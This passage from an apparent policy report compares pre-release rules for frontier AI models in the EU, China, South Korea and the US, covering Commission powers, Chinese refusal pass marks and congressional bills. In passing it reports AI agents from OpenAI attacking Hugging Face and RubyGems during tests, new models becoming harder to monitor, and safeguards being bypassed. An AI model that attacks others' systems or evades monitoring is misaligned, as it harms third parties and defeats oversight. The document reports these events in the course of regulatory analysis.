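The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy, unless national security law requires redactions. It must update the report when it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one in less than a month.

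The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different scenarios of harm. The company then doesn't have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of the report. The example framework that METR (2025) wrote for developers to copy includes a section on such models.

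### Companies that did not sign

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it. Companies that don't sign still have every duty in Article 55, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*).

The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It should also expect more requests for information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories benefit from less administrative work and greater legal certainty. Signatories may rely on the Code as evidence of compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, but Article 55 grants a presumption of compliance only for following such a standard. *AI,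 Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) incorrectly states that signatories who follow the Code also receive that presumption.

Signing the Code matters most when an assessment finds that a model is too risky, because signatories have promised to hold such a model back. If a company that has not signed releases one anyway, the Commission would have to argue that the release broke the general duty to mitigate systemic risks.

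### What the Commission can do

The developer decides whether to release the model, but the Commission can intervene after the release, or before it in urgent cases. The AI Office does most of this work for the Commission.

| Provision | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access |
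| Article 93 | Request compliance or mitigation measures; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market |

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The imaginary company, which has revenue of $2 billion, could be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million in California. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act intentionally or negligently, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93.

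The official text of *Article 93*, published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but leaves out Article 55. To demand better protections against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The text attaches no such condition to restricting or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Before any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding.

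*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, describes how evaluations and fines work. The European Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. These powers go well beyond those of US state officials.

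The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds, on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest thing in EU law to a veto on a release. A company might challenge the power in court, since the regulation is based on articles of the Act that provide for detailed arrangements on evaluations and fines. To use the power in time, the Commission would also have to know about the danger before release, when it may not yet have the Model Report.

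### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones not yet in informal contact with the office.

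The Commission took a harder tone in September, as more incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about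 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no fines or orders to restrict a model under these rules.

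The duty to report incidents has worked unevenly. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, whereas California's officials found that the attack did not meet their law's threshold. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another attack by its agents, on the software repository RubyGems in May. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but they must still judge which breaches are serious.

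The EU has amended the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in the summer of 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, and added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no change to the duties on systemic risk. The official text of Article 93, which incorporates the Omnibus, has no passages marked as amended.

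### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Act leaves open whether the Commission can investigate the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which both happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. Some lawyers told journalists that the exemption prevents the Commission from investigating the incidents.

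There are good arguments that the duties begin before release. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if the duties began only at release. The European Commission (2024) also pointed out that the Act's exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

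The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that a company uses widely in its own work than for one that exists only in an experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, which requires them to find the risks acceptable before they continue developing a model. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, so it cannot rely on the Code if the research exemption applies. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission would also struggle to use its emergency power over an unreleased model. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

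### Objections to the European approach

Companies set their own risk tiers under the Code, so they can set them high. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) acknowledges that the Code requires measurable tiers and limits on unacceptable risk, but finds that it gives too little guidance on how to put them into practice. Two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while each following its own framework.

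Defenders of the Code can reply that no agreed scale exists for these risks, so a number written into it would have been arbitrary and soon out of date. The Code instead requires a company to justify its limits to a regulator that can test the model and disagree. CSET judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The defenders' argument is sound, but it relies on the regulator having enough skilled people to challenge a company's reasoning. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

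In an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers similarly objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The requests for information since August do not resolve this objection, because they also rely on statements by the companies.

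Another concern is that confidentiality prevents outside researchers from checking most of the companies' reasoning. The Act protects what companies send the Commission, and the Code requires them to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and a company may be more candid with a regulator than with its competitors. The US laws partly make up for this, because the public can read a company's Californian transparency report, though it is less full than the European report that goes to the AI Office.

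The Code also gives risks to fundamental rights less attention than extreme dangers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes a dispute during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. The four named risks mostly reflect the first view. Signatories must still look for risks to rights, and the Commission lists such threats among those its rules address. But a company has more freedom in judging them, because it may use criteria other than tiers for risks outside the four.

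Developers object to the burden. When Meta refused to sign, it argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention tiers, safety margins or a Model Report. But a company that refuses the Code must still assess its model and persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. The Code limits repeated work by letting a company cover related models in one report and refer to documents it has already submitted. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, described the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, though he found the first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", less simple than the title suggested.

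## What do China and South Korea require before release?

China has set numerical pass marks for public AI services. For example, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. South Korea's law is closer to those of the EU and the US states. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to find and reduce risks but does not prescribe a test.

### China's assessment and filing

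China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that produce text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in China. Article 2, as translated by Digital Policy Alert, exempts a company's research, development and use of generative AI if the company does not offer the service to the public there, so the rules do not cover internal deployment.

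Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The phrase roughly means services that could influence what many people think or do. Providers apply for the assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Library of Congress, 2023). An earlier draft would have required this of every provider before launch. The final article covers fewer services, and in translation it doesn't mention a deadline or an approval.

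The authorities can still require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, order it to correct a breach, and suspend its service if it refuses or the breach is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first detailed version of the test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft. The provider may run the test itself or hire an outside agency, and it submits the report when it files. At least three responsible people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person who checked its legality. The legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles. A provider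 may build its service on another company's foundation model only if that model has been filed, which gives model developers a commercial reason to file.

### The pass marks

A national standard that keeps most of TC260's test, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) requires a provider to assemble three question banks, draw a random sample from each and put the sampled questions to the model.

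| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third bank must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age and health, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss every sensitive subject. The standard also requires that reviewers find at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 training data items acceptable, and it bars providers from using a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

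Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. Human reviewers find a listed risk in 70 of 1,000 answers, and software finds such risks in 85 of 1,000, so the chatbot passes both content checks. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, which also passes. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. Under the standard's method, failing any one check makes the model's output non-compliant.

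The company then loosens the chatbot's filter. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, but the chatbot now refuses only 282 of the questions it should refuse, below the required 285. It fails again because a looser filter makes it easier to meet the limit on wrongful refusals but harder to meet the minimum for correct ones.

A failed test does not automatically stop the launch. Under TC260's document, the company could report that it does not meet a provision, explain why and describe how it plans to comply. The report would then conclude that the company had "partially met" the requirements. Neither document obliges the regulator to reject such a filing. The legal weight of the numbers is also uncertain. The GB/T label means that the standard is a recommended national standard, and only the 90% mark appears in its main text. The refusal rates and sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for Reference".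 CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### The risks in the Chinese test

The standard lists 31 risks, nearly all of them about content. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

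TC260's 2024 document went slightly further, telling providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass marks for these risks, so a provider could comply without measuring them.

The 2025 standard leaves this passage out. It does require providers to check for hidden backdoors and monitor for attacks, but these measures mainly protect the model from outsiders. A request for a nerve agent recipe might fall under a listed risk, such as endangering national security or other people's health, but providers don't have to test their models with such a request or find out how much the models could help someone make the agent.

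### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after its enactment, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026). Article 32 contains the duty most like the American and European rules on frontier models. According to 김's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), it applies to a system only if training took at least 10^26 operations, the system uses the most advanced AI technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

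Exceeding that threshold is enough to make a model a frontier model under the US state laws, but in South Korea a system that exceeds it is still exempt if its likely effects are not serious enough. A company there therefore has to make a preliminary judgement about a system's risk before it knows whether the law requires a risk assessment.

A company with a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister does not license the release. The Act also applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

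In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice that would fill in the details. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the draft and objects to much of it in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). Under the draft, a company would have to report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days of that report, and explain the cause, the damage and its prevention plans within 15 days.

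BSA's strongest objection concerns companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 x 10^25 operations and a customer adds 2 x 10^25 in fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 x 10^26, so if the system also meets the other two conditions, the customer could have to meet all of Article 32's requirements, including assessing risks from the original training. The developer, which knows far more about that training, would have no duty because its model was below the threshold. BSA proposes making the customer responsible only for risks its changes create. This seems fair, but unless the law also placed a duty on the developer, nobody would be responsible for the original model's risks.

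BSA also wants companies to report only accidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage, as in California's definition. It argues that a vaguer definition would bring the ministry too many trivial reports and discourage companies from looking for risks. But California did not treat the Hugging Face attack as reportable under its definition, so a Korean law that copied it might not cover similar attacks.

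### High-impact AI and delayed fines

The Act has separate duties for "high-impact AI", a category based on what a system is used for, not on how much computation went into it. The list of uses in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) includes assessing schoolchildren, and the government can add others by decree. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that would require companies to manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records.

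Companies have struggled to tell whether these duties apply to them. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), gives the example of a bank that screens loan applications with its own AI. The bank could argue that the Act does not cover it because it provides loans, not AI. An applicant might then never learn that AI had scored the application. Kang also finds it unclear whether the list covers insurance premiums and automated investing as well as loans, or other personnel decisions as well as hiring. The government began revising its guideline on high-impact AI in September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026).

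South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for administrative fines, but the government planned from the start to delay them. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reported criticism of the delay and of the decree's narrow coverage, and some called the result "effectively unregulated". A delay gives companies time to learn vague rules, but it also means nobody tests those rules in a dispute.

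More changes are likely. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group to review the Act, and BSA expects the group to consider whether training computation is still the right measure. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) reported that the ministry also planned to finish a national master plan for AI safety in December.

### What a fixed test gains and loses

With a fixed test, a company knows before launch what it has to achieve. The maker of the Chinese chatbot that wrongly refused 18 questions knew that it had failed and by how much. But OpenAI and its critics could not agree on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had met a condition in OpenAI's own framework, and a Korean bank may not know whether the AI Basic Act covers it. A numerical test is also cheaper for a small company to run, and a regulator with few specialists can check the result.

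The Chinese test is only partly standardized, however. The state sets the pass marks, but each provider writes its own questions and its own criteria for judging the answers, so a score of 93% on one company's questions may mean less than 91% on another's. The standard also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a high score may partly show that the model has learned the questions. The standard recommends updating the banks monthly, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

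A model can also pass by chance. Suppose it wrongly refuses 30 of the 500 questions it should answer, or 6%. About one in six random samples of 300 will contain 15 or fewer of those 30 questions, which is few enough to pass. The standard does not limit how many samples a provider may draw, and after four attempts the provider has a slightly better than even chance of at least one pass.

A model can also pass on its average score while failing completely on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A model that gave a harmful answer to all of them would lose only 2.5 percentage points. In the smallest permitted refusal bank, 20 of the 500 questions may concern terrorism. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would score about 96% and still pass.

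These weaknesses are tolerable when the harm is an insult or a false statement, because one bad answer does limited damage and the provider can correct it. They matter far more for weapons, since a single useful answer may give someone all the help they need. A model that refuses 95% of such requests offers little protection against someone who can rephrase the request 20 times. Testing a model with single questions also shows little about what an AI agent will do over hours of work. An agent could break into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, without writing a sentence that the Chinese test forbids.

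Open-ended duties like South Korea's can cover such dangers without a change in the law, because a company has to look for whatever risks its system poses. But the company may look in the wrong places or stop too early, and the ministry needs enough expertise to notice. A law could combine the two approaches by setting fixed tests as a minimum for known harms and requiring a wider search for other risks. TC260's 2024 document came close to this but did not require evidence that a provider had looked for the wider risks. The EU's Code of Practice does require such evidence, though it lets each company set its own limits. For the most serious risks, a fixed test would also need questions the developer has not seen and a separate pass mark for each risk.

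## Who decides whether a powerful model may be released in the United States?

Legally, the developer decides. No federal statute or state law on frontier models requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. Even so, the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Several bills in Congress would replace such interventions with rules. They differ mainly on whether a company should need approval before every release or an official should only be able to stop a dangerous one.

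### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 in response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order told a group led by the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

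Under the procedure described in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the NSA first assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model then gives the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long these partners have access before the public does. Because their access comes after the government's, public release could take much longer than the 30-day review described in news reports.

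The NSA's assessment is also limited to hacking. It would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives officials no power to refuse a release, and developers may decline to take part. An earlier draft set the period of access at 90 days, which was later cut to 30. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered the cut a very small concession and thought the order was preparation for licensing.

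### From the export controls to the December deadlines

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released to the public. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans also lost access, possibly because an online service that cannot check every user's nationality can obey such a ban only by blocking everyone.

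The government apparently acted after Amazon reported that someone could get around the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. It had not run a formal test or agreed a threshold for danger with Anthropic. Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July.

OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to release it to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

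The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. It relies on voluntary cooperation, and an adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

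On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

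These pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the findings in the summer without missing any of the published deadlines.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing because the administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may use a model. The government had just taken a competitor's products off the market, so OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, also calls the result licensing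 in practice.

The government bases its answer on the text of the order, in which it promises to work "hand-in-hand" with industry and twice describes the arrangements as voluntary. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a reasonable request, and the action against Anthropic applied existing export law to one urgent case. The administration has also argued that heavy restrictions would make American AI less competitive, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

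OpenAI needed no licence to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, in the sense that doing so would have broken no known law. But it would have risked the treatment Anthropic had received two weeks earlier, and a sensible company would have waited. The critics' description is therefore fair for that launch. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still referred to approval before release as the administration's current approach. However, the arrangement lacks the features that make ordinary licensing tolerable for applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

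Critics also doubt that the administration has the legal authority. Just Security argues that a president could not lawfully require permission for all frontier models without a statute, that the June order cites none, and that courts would quickly block such a requirement. This argument is convincing about a general licence, but it does not settle whether the action of 12 June was lawful, because Congress has given the Commerce Department power over exports. Transformer objects that the department used export law for a purpose it was not meant to serve. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards.

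Anthropic would have had few ordinary grounds for a legal challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts most decisions made under it from normal public comment and court review requirements. A company can still argue that the government exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but it could lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

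### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The FRONTIER Act was the first detailed bill to give the government explicit power to stop a model. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They introduced the shorter bill on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

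The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
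| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

The first two tiers resemble the state laws. The third adds an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses and the developer hires. To get a licence, an IVO must show it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. While the yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework, the IVO must judge whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. The bill sets that standard by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.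 The IVO's assessment also covers models the company uses only internally.

An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. If the IVO recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time.

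The bill does not require a developer to wait for any of this before releasing a model. A very large developer could receive a report in March and release a much stronger model in April. If the new model undermined the IVO's earlier conclusions, the IVO would have to report this within seven days of realising it, but the model might already be on sale by then. The bill also does not directly require developers to adopt the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

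The imaginary company from the earlier sections might never have to deal with an IVO. Suppose its revenue over three years was $3 billion and it spent $4 billion on AI. It would be a large developer, well below the third tier, even if its latest model were as dangerous as any competitor's. It would need a framework and a yearly compliance audit, but no outside body would have to judge whether the framework was adequate. The government could still stop its model, because emergency orders apply to every frontier developer.

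### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a referral. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them.

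The term is broader than it sounds, because the bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to exist now, so the disaster itself could be years away. A court might give more weight to the word "imminent".

The procedure starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, and must describe the source of the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A narrow order might close a model to one group of users or require a particular safeguard.

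The developer can then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The hearing takes place inside the department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints. To issue a final order, the Secretary must go beyond a preliminary determination by setting out the facts and reasons in a written finding and, if the department has published relevant test methods, applying those methods to the model. The table shows the longest timetable for a developer that asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

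| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | Without a final order, the provisional order would have lapsed |
| 132 | The final order lapses, 90 days after its issue, unless the Secretary renews it |

An early application can shorten this, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. If the developer applied on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 15, the department would have until day 22 to issue a final order. It could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. It could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

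Except for certain constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final one, so a company could lose a product for six weeks without court review. After the final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and an appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit.

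The penalties are much larger than in the state laws. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

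The bill would also make an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic for that reason. It could perhaps have cited another reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign governments, because the clause leaves export law in place for other purposes.

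A law can thus make it harder to stop a model than it is today. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) makes this criticism of a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could prevent stronger regulation later.

### What the revision changed

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act, most importantly by changing how it would override state laws. The June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed that draft because it would have stopped states from adopting even mild rules on transparency and testing. The July bill set no end date for the override but limited it to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits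 and incident reporting. Public Knowledge endorsed this version, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

It was also unclear which state laws the July bill would displace. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the bill targets. But the bill's text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. A developer and a state attorney general could have disagreed about whether California's SB 53, which was already in force, imposed "new" obligations.

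Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 53 and pass AB 1. The revision still relies on IVOs and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor, though Trahan has said she is still talking to him.

The change reflects a wider shift away from overriding stronger state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked for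 independent audits and government-written safety standards. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in requiring permission. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model needs approval before release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on IVOs to examine the models. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to make it compulsory (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

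The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, as in the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

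| | Who examines the model, besides the developer | Who can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2026 | NSA, for hacking ability | Commerce Department, through export controls; otherwise by request | Unaffected |
| FRONTIER Act, July | IVO, for very large developers | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Overridden on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVO | The government, if a model is dangerous | Kept |
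| MONITOR Act | IVO | The government, by withholding approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Kept |

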